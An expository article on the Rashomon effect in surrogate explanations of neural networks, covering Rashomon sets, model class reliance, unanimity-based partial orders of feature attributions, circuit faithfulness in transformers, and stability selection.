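# Drawing conclusions only from properties shared by all equally faithful surrogates

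## Why one network has many equally faithful surrogates

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that a researcher builds to stand in for a neural network. The network is hard to read because it turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output using thousands to billions of numerical weights adjusted during training. A surrogate is small enough to read, so people study it and draw conclusions about the network. But one network usually has many surrogates that match it about equally well, and these can support quite different conclusions. One proposal is to draw conclusions only from properties that all the equally good surrogates share.

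### Matching a network

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a mid-1990s algorithm that builds a surrogate for a trained network. The surrogate is a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input that ends in a prediction. To choose each question, TREPAN generates new inputs, runs the network on them, and searches for the question that best separates the network's outputs. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm has a fixed data set, so it runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN avoids this problem because the network can produce an output for any input.

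Craven and Shavlik then reported each tree's accuracy, the percentage of test examples it classified correctly, and its fidelity, the percentage on which it agreed with the network, whether or not the network was right. On a heart-disease data set, the network classified 84.5% of patients correctly and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. Across four tasks, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%, with trees of at most 15 questions. Many later writers call fidelity "faithfulness". Both words mean how closely a surrogate matches the network on a stated set of inputs or of interventions inside the network.

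A surrogate can match its network 100% of the time. *NN2Rules* (2022), for example, describes a method that breaks a network down completely into a list of if-then rules, so that the list agrees with the network by construction. A shorter list, with only some of the rules, is easier to understand, and on a data set about income it still matched the network 99.2% of the time. Anyone who wants a readable surrogate will usually have to accept some mismatch. The largest mismatch they will accept is the tolerance, written ε.

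With that, the central definition is short. Let g be the network. Let H be the surrogate family, meaning every surrogate the method allows, such as all trees with at most 15 questions. Let d(h, g) be the mismatch between a surrogate h and the network, for instance the share of test examples on which they disagree. The Rashomon set is then

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, h \in H : d(h, g) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

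and a shared claim is a statement true of every h in R(ε). Someone has to choose H, d and ε, and a different choice of any of them can change what counts as shared.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that treats all explanations of networks as surrogates, spells out what goes into d. There the mismatch is an average over questions about the network:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[ D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{surrogate } e\text{'s answer to } q) \big]$$

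μ determines which questions count and how heavily, and D measures the error on each one. A question may be "what is the output for this input?" or "what would the output be if we set this internal unit to zero?" Two surrogates with the same error on the first kind of question can have different errors on the second.

### Where the name comes from

The term "Rashomon Effect" comes from statistics, where models are fitted to data rather than to a network. Leo Breiman coined it in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after the Japanese film in which four people describe the same incident very differently. He meant that a class of models often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. For example, an analyst who wants the best linear equation using five of 30 variables has about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and generally many of them come within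 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in the first equation and −13.2 in the third.

He had seen the same thing in practice. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions, again with about equal error.

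Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made the set itself the object of study. Their ε-Rashomon set contains every model f in a class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(f, Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}}, Z) + \varepsilon$$

Z is a data point, so the loss measures error against what actually happened, and the aim is to learn about the world. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes from this that modellers can't determine which model generated the data.

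Replacing the world with a network changes the situation in a few ways. The thing that generated the outputs is no longer hidden, since g is a file on a computer, and its owner can run it on any input or alter any part of it. The tolerance also gets a natural zero. With data, nobody knows the lowest error anyone could reach, which is why Fisher and colleagues need a reference model, and why *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) sets its tolerance relative to the best loss observed so far. With a network, a perfect match has mismatch zero, and one can see how far the family falls short of it. (If ε is smaller than that shortfall, the Rashomon set is empty.)

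A surrogate can match a network closely and still predict real outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate had an R² (the share of variance accounted for, where 1 is perfect) of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. On the actual costs, the network scored 0.87 and a linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. So a theorem or experiment about one kind of Rashomon set doesn't automatically carry over to the other, and most existing work is about models fitted to data.

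Fisher and colleagues also studied an in-between case, COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. They couldn't look inside it, so they fitted models to its scores. Their target was another model, as with a surrogate, but they had only a fixed table of its outputs and couldn't run it on new inputs.

### Two trees that match perfectly

Suppose a network that approves or refuses loans has two yes/no inputs: x₁, whether the applicant is married, and x₂, whether the applicant files taxes jointly. In every available record, x₁ and x₂ are equal. The network approves the applicants with two yeses and refuses those with two noes.

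Let H be the set of trees with a single question. Tree A approves if x₁ is yes, and tree B approves if x₂ is yes. Both match the network on every record, so with ε = 0 the Rashomon set is {A, B}.

Trees A and B have no feature in common, since A uses marital status and B uses tax filing instead, so a list of the features that every good surrogate uses is empty. But "uses marital status or tax filing" is true of both trees. Whether the surrogates share any property therefore depends on whether one considers "or" statements as well as statements about single features.

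The surviving statement, that the network uses at least one of x₁ and x₂, is true in this case because the network's output varies from record to record and it has no other inputs. But if the network had a third input, x₃, that also equaled the others in every record and was kept out of H, the network might depend only on x₃. Both trees would still match it perfectly and support the same statement, which would then be false.

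Exact duplicates like these are an idealisation, but near-duplicates are common. Fisher and colleagues give the example of age and accumulated wealth, both of which may help predict a promotion. When two predictors carry much the same information, some good models will rely more on one and some on the other.

### Outputs, inputs and internal parts

A surrogate may have to support quite different sorts of claim, and the two trees aren't equally useful for all of them.

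High faithfulness is direct evidence for claims about what the network outputs, such as "it refuses everyone who answers no twice", at least on the inputs tested. But when ε is above zero, a tree that agrees with the network on 94% of patients may disagree with it about the patient in question.

Other claims are about which inputs the output depends on, and the two trees show that even perfect faithfulness may not determine the answer. People often express such claims as attributions, numbers that measure how much each input feature contributed to one output. Attributions have the same problem. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of surrogates for engineering simulators, warns that equally accurate surrogates can give entirely conflicting attributions for the same system.

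Finally, some claims are about which internal parts of the network produce its output. A tree fitted to outputs can't support these claims, because nothing in the tree corresponds to any part of the network. Researchers instead build the surrogate from pieces of the network itself.

### Circuits and ablation

Most of this work is on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, which later components read. One can therefore draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. A circuit is a subgraph that supposedly carries out some task.

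One much-studied task is completing the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the network on the sentence, ablate (overwrite) everything outside the circuit, and check whether the network still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". They can also ablate the circuit and leave the rest alone, which should make performance collapse.

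The choice of what to overwrite with matters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes four options. Zero ablation puts in zeros and noise ablation disturbs the input with random noise, and both can push the network into states it never normally enters. Mean ablation puts in a component's average value over many inputs, and resample ablation puts in the value the component had on a similar sentence with different names. These last two remove only the information that varies from sentence to sentence, so the circuit can still use whatever stays constant, such as the fact that a name comes next. Researchers must also choose between ablating a node, which changes what every later component reads, and ablating an edge, which changes what just one of them reads. The paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used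 the same method, and that scores for the same circuit moved a good deal with small changes of method. The ablation method is therefore part of the definition of d, and a claim that a circuit is "faithful" is incomplete unless it states the method.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the usual scoring formula. Let m be the gap between the network's raw scores for the right and the wrong answer. For a circuit C in a model M,

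$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C, x) - m(\varnothing, x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M, x) - m(\varnothing, x)]}$$

where m(C, x) is the gap with everything outside C ablated and m(∅, x) is the gap with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone recovers the full model's average gap. Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit ablated and the rest kept, and ideally it is 0. On subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents"), Arora and colleagues got close to both ideals with about 200 neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, in a model with 8 billion weights.

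The formula compares averages, so a circuit can score 1 while being too confident on some sentences and not confident enough on others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next word, which is zero only when the distributions are identical.

Circuits have the same problem as the two trees. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which an input bit X feeds two internal nodes, A and B. Each node copies X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If one node is zeroed out, the other still gives the right output. So the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful by the ordinary test, although the network contains both pathways. In statistical terms, the explanation is not identifiable, meaning that more than one candidate passes the available tests.

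This happens in real language models too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for circuits that do the John-and-Mary task, and penalised the search for reusing edges it had already found. They obtained one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Each picked the right name 100% of the time with every other edge set to zero, and they shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of all the edges in either. Picking the right name is a looser standard than reproducing the network's probabilities, so these aren't quite perfect matches to the network, but both are good circuits by the usual criteria. Part of the reason, as Chen and colleagues see it, is the number of possible circuits. The edge densities they report imply a graph of about 32,500 edges, which has 2^32,500 subgraphs. Passing the test isn't easy, since the 96% of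 edges left after removing the first circuit pick the right name only 46% of the time. But with so many subgraphs, even a tiny fraction that pass can be a great many circuits.

### What to do with the whole set

Researchers have responded to this in several ways. They can report the range of answers across the Rashomon set, or only the claims all its members agree on. They can refit the surrogate on many random subsamples of the data and keep the parts that recur in most of them. They can average the explanations that different surrogates give. Or they can add tests, such as new inputs or interventions, to rule out some of the surrogates.

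Any of these should be judged by whether the resulting claims are true of the network as well as its surrogates, and whether they are strong enough to act on. In the loan example, the claim that the network uses marital status or tax filing is true as long as those are the only two inputs, but it is weak. If the law forbids lenders to consider marital status, an auditor who knows only this claim can't say whether the lender is breaking the law.

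## Reporting only what every good surrogate agrees on

In the loan example, an auditor who found only tree A would report that the network uses marital status, and one who found only tree B would report that it uses tax filing. A cautious auditor would report only what is true of both trees. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues state this rule for models fitted to data in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2023): "only consider statements on which all models with good performance agree".

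One argument for the rule is that a claim shared by all good surrogates doesn't depend on the random seed or fitting algorithm that produced a particular one. Another is that if at least one good surrogate matches the network on some property, then whatever all good surrogates share about that property is also true of the network. This holds even if the network doesn't belong to the surrogate family. When Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, they assumed only that their class contained some good model that relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did.

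Saying that every surrogate within ε has property P is the same as saying that no surrogate from this family can match the network that closely without P. In the loan example, every good tree uses marital status or tax filing, because a tree that ignores both has to give every applicant the same answer and so gets one of the two groups entirely wrong.

For quantities, the natural version of the rule is to report the smallest and largest values over the Rashomon set. A unanimous claim then describes where that range lies, for example entirely above zero.

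### How much good models rely on a feature

Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by scrambling the feature and seeing how much the model's loss grows. Let X₁ be the feature of interest, X₂ the other features and Y the outcome. Draw two data points a and b independently, and give b the X₁ value of a while leaving the rest of b alone. The model reliance of f on X₁ is

$$MR(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f, (Y^{b}, X_1^{a}, X_2^{b})\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f, (Y, X_1, X_2)\big)}$$

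A value of 2 means that scrambling X₁ doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that it makes no difference. To apply this to a surrogate, let Y be the network's output, so that the loss measures mismatch with the network. A surrogate that matches the network perfectly has zero loss, which makes the ratio undefined. Subtracting the two losses instead of dividing them avoids this problem, and a value of 0 then means no reliance on X₁.

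Suppose the lender's network approves half of all applicants. Scrambling marital status makes tree A disagree with the network half the time, so its reliance on marital status, measured as a difference, is 0.5, and its reliance on tax filing is 0. For tree B, the two values are reversed.

Model class reliance is the range of these values over the Rashomon set:

$$\Big[\min_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} MR(f),\ \max_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} MR(f)\Big]$$

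"Every good model uses this feature" then means that the lower end is above the no-reliance value. If the minimum of the ratio is above 1, every good model has a reliance above 1. If even one good model has a reliance of 1 or less, then so does the minimum, and the claim fails. "Uses" here means "relies on for accuracy". A model whose output shifts with the feature, but without any effect on its average loss, still has a reliance of 1. (Values below 1 are possible too. A model might treat a feature as raising the outcome when it actually lowers it. But usually there is a model at least as good that doesn't rely on the feature at all.)

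If the upper end of the range is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and a modeller can drop it without making the model much worse. Fisher and colleagues used the range this way on COMPAS and concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. A list of the features that every good model uses would not have shown this, because it leaves out the upper ends.

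### Features that stand in for each other

In the loan example, every good tree uses at least one of marital status and tax filing. The two features' separate ranges don't show this, because both run from 0 to 0.5, which is consistent with a good tree that uses neither.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2020) keeps the information that separate ranges lose. It represents each good model's reliance on every feature as a single vector, and the variable importance cloud is the set of these vectors. For the two trees, the cloud consists of the points (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). It doesn't contain (0, 0), so it supports the "or" claim that the separate ranges couldn't.

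When there are more than two features, Dong and Rudin plot the cloud for one pair at a time. If the plot slopes downward, good models that rely more on one feature rely less on the other, which often happens when the two are correlated. If it slopes upward, the features tend to be important together.

For linear models with uncorrelated features, they derive the cloud's exact shape, an ellipsoid. Centre the data at zero, leave out regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients), and let L* be the lowest achievable loss. If a good model may exceed that loss by at most εL*, its reliance on feature j lies in the range

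$$\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[X_jY]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j)} \;\pm\; 2\,\big|\mathbb{E}[X_jY]\big|\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon L^*}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j)}}$$

The lower end is above zero exactly when E[XⱼY]²/Var(Xⱼ), the increase in loss from dropping feature j, is greater than εL*. So every good linear model relies on the feature if and only if dropping it raises the loss by more than the tolerance, which is again the impossibility reading of a shared claim.

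When features are correlated, the cloud is no longer an ellipsoid, so Dong and Rudin approximate it with one. The approximation is better when the Rashomon set is small or the correlations are weak, but strongly correlated features are the most likely to substitute for each other.

### From agreement to a partial order

Clouds get hard to read as features multiply: 15 features make 105 pairs. Laberge and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is what one can say about the ranking of features behind a single prediction. They start from attributions such as SHAP values. A SHAP value is the average change in the output when one sets a feature to its actual value instead of a value from some background data, averaged over all the orders in which one could set the features. For a model h and an input x, the attributions φᵢ add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction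 over the background data:

$$G(h, x) = h(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z}[h(z)] = \sum_i \phi_i(h, x)$$

Their procedure for an input x is then:

1. Check that the gap has the same sign in every good model. If some good models put this house above the average price and others put it below, there is no agreed fact to explain.
2. Keep each feature whose attribution has the same sign in every good model, and drop the others.
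3. For each pair of remaining features, declare i no more important than j if |φᵢ| ≤ |φⱼ| in every good model. If good models disagree about the pair, leave it unranked.

One doesn't need a list of good models to do this. Feature i has a unanimously positive attribution if its minimum over the Rashomon set is above zero, and a unanimously negative one if its maximum is below zero. For a pair with agreed signs sᵢ and sⱼ (each +1 or −1), the test is

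$$\sup_{h \in R(\varepsilon)} \big[ s_i\phi_i(h,x) - s_j\phi_j(h,x) \big] \le 0$$

It matters that both features are inside the same maximum. Suppose two features have attributions of 1 and 2 in one good model, and 3 and 4 in another. Their ranges, 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, overlap, so comparing ranges would leave the pair unranked. But the second feature has the larger attribution in both models, and the test above detects this.

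The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs are incomparable. A usable ranking has to be transitive, meaning that if i ranks below j and j ranks below k, then i ranks below k. Unanimity guarantees this. If all good models agree on the first two comparisons, then |φᵢ| ≤ |φⱼ| and |φⱼ| ≤ |φₖ| in every good model, so |φᵢ| ≤ |φₖ| in every good model too.

Keeping what most good surrogates agree on may not give a consistent ranking. Suppose three good surrogates rank three features as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two out of three put A above B, two out of three put B above C, and two out of three put C above A, so the majority ranking is circular. Requiring 90% agreement doesn't remove the problem. If ten surrogates rank ten features, and their rankings are the ten rotations of one list, nine out of ten put each feature above the next one in the list, and nine out of ten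 put the last feature above the first.

### Five networks, two houses and two defendants

Laberge and colleagues first tried the idea on a toy problem where they knew the right answer. They generated 1,000 points with four features from the function

$$y = -8\cos(x_1 - x_2)\cos(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5\,x_3$$

plus a little noise. The fourth feature has no effect, and x₁ and x₂ play exactly symmetric roles. They trained five small neural networks on these points. The typical (root-mean-square) errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, which is small next to the outcome's standard deviation of 4.91. Then they computed SHAP values for one input at which all four features had the same value.

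Four of the networks ranked x₂ above x₁. The fifth, which had the second-lowest error of the five (0.512), ranked x₁ above x₂. All five gave x₁, x₂ and x₃ positive attributions and ranked both x₁ and x₂ above x₃, but the sign of x₄'s attribution differed among them. The unanimity rule therefore drops x₄, the irrelevant feature, and leaves x₁ and x₂ unranked, as the symmetry requires. Averaging the five networks' attributions would have ranked x₂ first.

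The next test used real data, the prices of 1,446 houses. Each model was a sum of one curve or line per feature, and a model counted as good if its error was at most $200 above the lowest. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, the best-fitting model gave the lack of a garage a clearly negative attribution, but other good models gave it a positive one, so garage area drops out of the explanation. The poor quality of the materials and the very small first floor remain at the top. For the third most expensive house, the large garage raised the price in all good models, so garage area stays in the explanation, although its rank relative to the size of either floor varied between models.

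An analyst who looked only at the best-fitting model would have reported the missing garage as a reason for the low price, with no hint that an almost equally good model contradicts this. However, Laberge and colleagues had removed one feature from each strongly correlated pair beforehand, because they expected such pairs to increase disagreement. With all the original features, the partial order might have contained much less.

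A claim shared by all the good models can still be false. Their predictions for the expensive house ranged from $350,000 to $415,000, so every one implied that it would sell for under $420,000, but it sold for $466,000. The tolerance limits a model's average error, so all the good models can still be wrong in the same direction about a particular case. Surrogates can share an error about a network in the same way.

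Their COMPAS experiment is closer to the surrogate setting, because they fitted the models to another system's scores. They compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, whom COMPAS scored 6 out of 10, with a 54-year-old white man with three priors, whom it scored 3. In the best-fitting model, race accounted for part of the difference. But when they included models with a loss up to 2% above the minimum, some gave being Black a negative attribution, so the models no longer agreed that race accounted for part of the difference. All the good models still gave age the largest role. These results are limited evidence about COMPAS, because the models' typical error was about 2.1 points on a ten-point scale and they used seven features, whereas COMPAS uses 137. Laberge and colleagues warn against reading the results as facts about COMPAS.

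Agreement can also depend on the attribution method. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* compared 27 good models of wine quality. According to LIME, which fits a small linear model around each input, the models had the same top feature on practically every input. According to SHAP, about 12% of the comparisons between two models gave different top features. The models were the same in both cases, so agreement on attributions partly reflects the method used to compute them.

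### Why a sample overstates agreement

If Laberge and colleagues had stopped after training the four networks that put x₂ first, all four would have agreed, and the rule would have allowed a ranking that contradicts the symmetry of the function. If one training run in five produces the opposite ranking, there is about a 41% chance that none of four runs will produce it.

The problem is general. Let S be a sample of good surrogates from the full Rashomon set R. Whatever is true of every member of R is true of every member of S, because the members of S all belong to R. The reverse doesn't follow. So

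$$\{\text{claims true of all of } R\} \subseteq \{\text{claims true of all of } S\}$$

The intersection over a sample always contains the intersection over the whole set, and usually contains more. Sampling therefore errs only towards too much agreement and ranges that are too narrow. A sample can refute a shared claim, since one good counterexample is enough, but it can't establish one. For instance, the two GPT-2 circuits that Chen and colleagues found have 96 edges in common, which proves that at most 96 edges belong to every circuit that passes their test, but not that any edge does.

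In practice, sampling can miss most of the good trees. A common way to sample them is to refit a tree algorithm on many random resamples of the data. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) compared this with PRAXIS, their own method for finding nearly all good trees. On four large data sets, refitting for as long as PRAXIS ran found either none of the good trees or a small fraction of them. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) studied trees that predict numbers and found that, in one minute, refitting produced orders of magnitude fewer good trees than their systematic search.

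A small sample can still be fine for other purposes. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that sampling usually recovers only a subset of the Rashomon set, but that this subset can still yield meaningful statistics. Arslan and colleagues provide some evidence for this from a comparison of the best 100 trees with the best 10,000. They measured each feature's importance by how much the losses of a group of trees worsened without it. On 26 of 29 data sets, the two groups' lists of the five most important features were largely the same. But this measure pools many trees, so a few unusual ones barely affect it. A claim that all good surrogates agree fails if there is a single exception, which a small sample is likely to miss.

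Shrinking the surrogate family has the same effect as sampling. Most methods for listing good trees accept only yes/no features, so an analyst must cut a continuous feature such as income at a few thresholds. In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) developed the first method that lists every good tree while allowing all possible thresholds. As they gradually added thresholds, they found more good trees, more features that appeared in at least one of them, and more data points on which good trees gave conflicting predictions. On some data sets, new features were still appearing late in the run. An analyst who used only the first few thresholds would therefore have reported agreement that doesn't hold across the full family.

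### Which families allow an exact answer

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that listing every good model is generally intractable. Even with 20 yes/no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. For particular model families, it is possible either to list the whole set with a clever enough search or to compute its extremes without listing its members, an approach that *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls enumeration-free. The second approach is often enough, because checking that all the models agree requires only a minimum or a maximum.

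Linear models with squared error are the easiest case because their Rashomon set is an ellipsoid in the space of coefficients. A formula gives the minimum and maximum over this set of any attribution that is linear in the coefficients. Laberge and colleagues extend this to the sums of curves they used for house prices and to kernel ridge regression, the more flexible method they used for COMPAS.

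Laberge and colleagues also treat random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. They train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that averages at least m of them. The smallest attribution any such forest can give a feature is the average of the m smallest attributions among the 1,000 trees. They choose m so that every forest they consider is within the tolerance. On a data set about income, m was 798. The optimisation is exact, but it covers only some of the good forests, since smaller forests may be good too. They call this a conservative estimate of the Rashomon set, but it makes claims of unanimity easier to reach, because leaving out good forests can only increase the apparent agreement.

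For decision trees, several algorithms can list the entire set. The one by Arslan and colleagues produces trees in order from best to worst, so a user can stop early and still have the best ones. Exact listing can be slow. On a data set about customer churn with 472 yes/no features, it took more than 34 hours, while PRAXIS, an approximate method, took 35 seconds. On the data sets where Heile and colleagues could check it against an exact list, PRAXIS found on average at least 98% of the good trees, but the missing trees could include the only exception to a claim. Exact methods also exist for rule lists and rule sets, although *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* reports that they scale poorly as the tolerance and the number of rules grow.

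These tree algorithms are for models fitted to data, but they count how many labels a tree gets wrong. If one replaces the labels with a network's outputs, they count disagreements with the network, and the same algorithms list surrogates. One complication is that the score they use also penalises size:

$$\text{score}(t) = \text{number of errors} + \gamma \times \text{number of leaves}$$

In many of the experiments, the penalty γ for each leaf (an endpoint of the tree) is 2% of the number of data points, so an extra leaf offsets its penalty only if it corrects the tree's output on at least 2% of them. A larger tree that matches the network more closely can therefore fall outside the set. Finding what all faithful trees in the family share, regardless of size, would require a lower penalty, which makes the search harder.

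For neural networks, Fisher and colleagues leave computing model class reliance as an open problem, and Laberge and colleagues suspect that the Rashomon set may be too large to estimate realistically. This is less of a worry for ordinary surrogates, which people choose for their simplicity, than for circuits. None of the algorithms above lists circuits, and a search that finds a few of them has the same limits as any other sample.

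### From the tested inputs to all inputs

Even an exhaustive list of surrogates is complete only for the inputs on which someone measured the mismatch. A surrogate might be within the tolerance on average over all the inputs of interest but slightly exceed it on the measured sample, and so be left off the list. A claim could then be true of every listed surrogate but false of one that should have been included.

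Fisher and colleagues dealt with this by enlarging the tolerance, but their guaranteed bounds were too wide to be practical, and they used resampling to gauge the uncertainty instead. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, prove a more direct guarantee. Suppose the loss lies between ℓ_min and ℓ_max, and C is an upper bound on the number of good models. Compute

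$$\varepsilon_n = (\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(C/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of data points. Raise the loss threshold by εₙ, plus the largest size penalty any model could incur. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set computed on the sample contains every model that is good on the whole population. If a fixed property, such as which questions a tree asks, is common to the enlarged set, every truly good model has it too.

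For an error rate between 0 and 1, a million good models and δ = 0.1, εₙ is about 2.8 percentage points with 10,000 data points and about 0.28 percentage points with a million. Surrogates have an advantage here over models fitted to data, because a researcher can run the network on as many new inputs as they can obtain, without waiting for real outcomes.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the guarantee on four partly artificial data sets, built so that they knew which trees the computed set had to contain, with sample sizes from 100 to 500,000. Without the adjustment, the computed sets left out necessary trees at every sample size, but with it they contained all of them at least 90% of the time, as intended. Quantities such as model reliance need a further margin because each model's reliance is also estimated from the sample. Without that margin, the intervals for samples above 10,000 never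 covered the true reliance of all the necessary trees.

Raising the threshold leaves fewer shared properties to report, because a larger set of surrogates has less in common. In data on credit applicants, the best tree was wrong 29% of the time, and every nearly optimal tree relied on a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies. Once the set includes trees that are wrong 32% of the time, it is no longer guaranteed that every tree relies on that score.

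### One odd surrogate

The obvious objection to requiring unanimity is that it is too strict. Laberge and colleagues raise it themselves, noting that the rule discards a claim if 999 good models support it and one contradicts it. An alternative is to require only 90% or 99% agreement.

They reply, in part, that only perfect agreement guarantees a transitive ranking. A ranking based on, say, 90% agreement can be repaired, but then it becomes hard to explain why it includes a particular comparison. With unanimity, a pair is ranked if all good models agree on its order and left unranked if two of them disagree.

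They also reply that if the tolerance ε marks the point at which performance is satisfactory, the odd model is satisfactory, and its existence is enough to put the claim in doubt. If it were worse than the other 999, a slightly smaller ε would exclude it and restore the consensus. This wouldn't have worked in the toy experiment, because the network that disagreed was the second best, and excluding it would have excluded three of the other four as well.

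Another reason to require unanimity is that counting surrogates is a poor way to weigh evidence. Two trees that apply the same two tests in a different order can give identical outputs for every input, but they are counted separately. If a family of surrogates allows many versions of one explanation and few of another, the count will favour the first, whatever the network does. So if a claim holds for 999 out of 1,000 surrogates, it doesn't follow that the claim has a 99.9% probability of being true of the network.

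The reply is weaker when the odd surrogate only just falls within ε, because ε is usually somewhat arbitrary and the claim then depends on its exact value, which nobody can justify. It is also weaker when the family is very large, because a thorough search may turn up a contrived surrogate that matches the network on the tested inputs and behaves strangely everywhere else. In both cases it seems better to report the exception than to drop the claim without mentioning it. An auditor could state the claim along with the mismatch of the best surrogate that contradicts it. If the best surrogate overall disagrees with the network on 1% of applicants, and the best one that contradicts the claim disagrees on 9%, the claim would hold at any tolerance below 9%.

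## Keeping the parts that recur under resampling

For most surrogate families, including circuits, nobody can list every good surrogate. An easier approach is to fit a surrogate many times, each time to a different random subset of the data, and keep only the parts that appear in most of the fits. This requires only an algorithm that produces one surrogate and enough computing time to run it perhaps 100 times, without setting a tolerance or searching the whole family.

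### Stability selection

The standard version of this idea comes from statistics and is about models fitted to data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, wanted to find out which of many variables affect an outcome. They started from an existing selection algorithm such as the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The set of variables the lasso picks can change a lot with small changes in the data, so they put it inside a loop:

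1. Draw a random half of the data points.
2. Run the algorithm on that half and record which variables it picks.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and compute how often the algorithm picked each variable.
4. Keep the variables whose frequency is at least some threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

They tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium. The variables were the activity levels of 4,088 genes, and the outcome was vitamin B2 production. To know which selections were wrong, they shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any relation between the shuffled genes and the outcome. An ordinary lasso, with its penalty set to predict well, picked 14 of the shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all among the six unshuffled ones.

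The procedure also comes with a bound on mistakes. Let p be the number of variables, q the average number that the algorithm picks from one half of the data, and V the number of irrelevant variables that survive the threshold. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

With p = 1000, q = 30 and π = 0.9, the bound is 900/(0.8 × 1000), or about 1.1, so one should expect at most about one irrelevant variable among those kept. With π = 0.6, the bound rises to 4.5.

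The formula is easiest to understand through a variant in *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011), which repeatedly splits the data into two halves and uses both. If the algorithm picks a variable from 90% of all halves, it must pick that variable from both halves in at least 80% of the splits, which is the 2π − 1 in the formula. Suppose the algorithm picks any given irrelevant variable from at most q/p = 3% of halves. The two halves have no data points in common, so it picks the variable from both at most 0.09% of the time. A frequency that averages 0.09% can reach 80% with a probability of at most 0.09/80, or about 0.11%. Over 1,000 variables, the expected number of irrelevant variables that reach 80% is therefore at most about 1.1.

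The 3% figure depends on two assumptions. The first, which is mild, is that the algorithm does no worse than random guessing. The second is that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels wouldn't change the pattern of selections. An irrelevant variable that correlates with a relevant one violates this assumption, because it will get picked more often than the rest. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is stronger than one would wish, but they found that the bound held up well on real data.

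Shah and Samworth need neither assumption, but their guarantee is different. Their bound applies to the selected variables that the algorithm itself rarely picks, rather than to irrelevant variables. If the algorithm picks 50 of 1,000 variables and π is 0.6, then stability selection keeps, on average, at most a quarter as many variables of below-average selection frequency as a single run would. They argue that nothing more can be guaranteed in general, since the method can only find out which variables the underlying algorithm tends to select. Stability selection will therefore select the wrong variables if the algorithm reliably does.

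### Equally good parts split the vote

In the loan example, marital status and tax filing are equal in every record. Suppose an auditor draws random halves of the records and fits a one-question tree to each. Trees A and B tie on every half, so the result depends only on how the algorithm breaks ties. If it breaks them at random, it picks each feature about half the time, and a threshold of 0.9 removes both. If it always takes the feature in the first column, it picks marital status every time. The auditor would then have a perfectly stable finding that the network uses marital status, even though tree B matches the network just as well without it.

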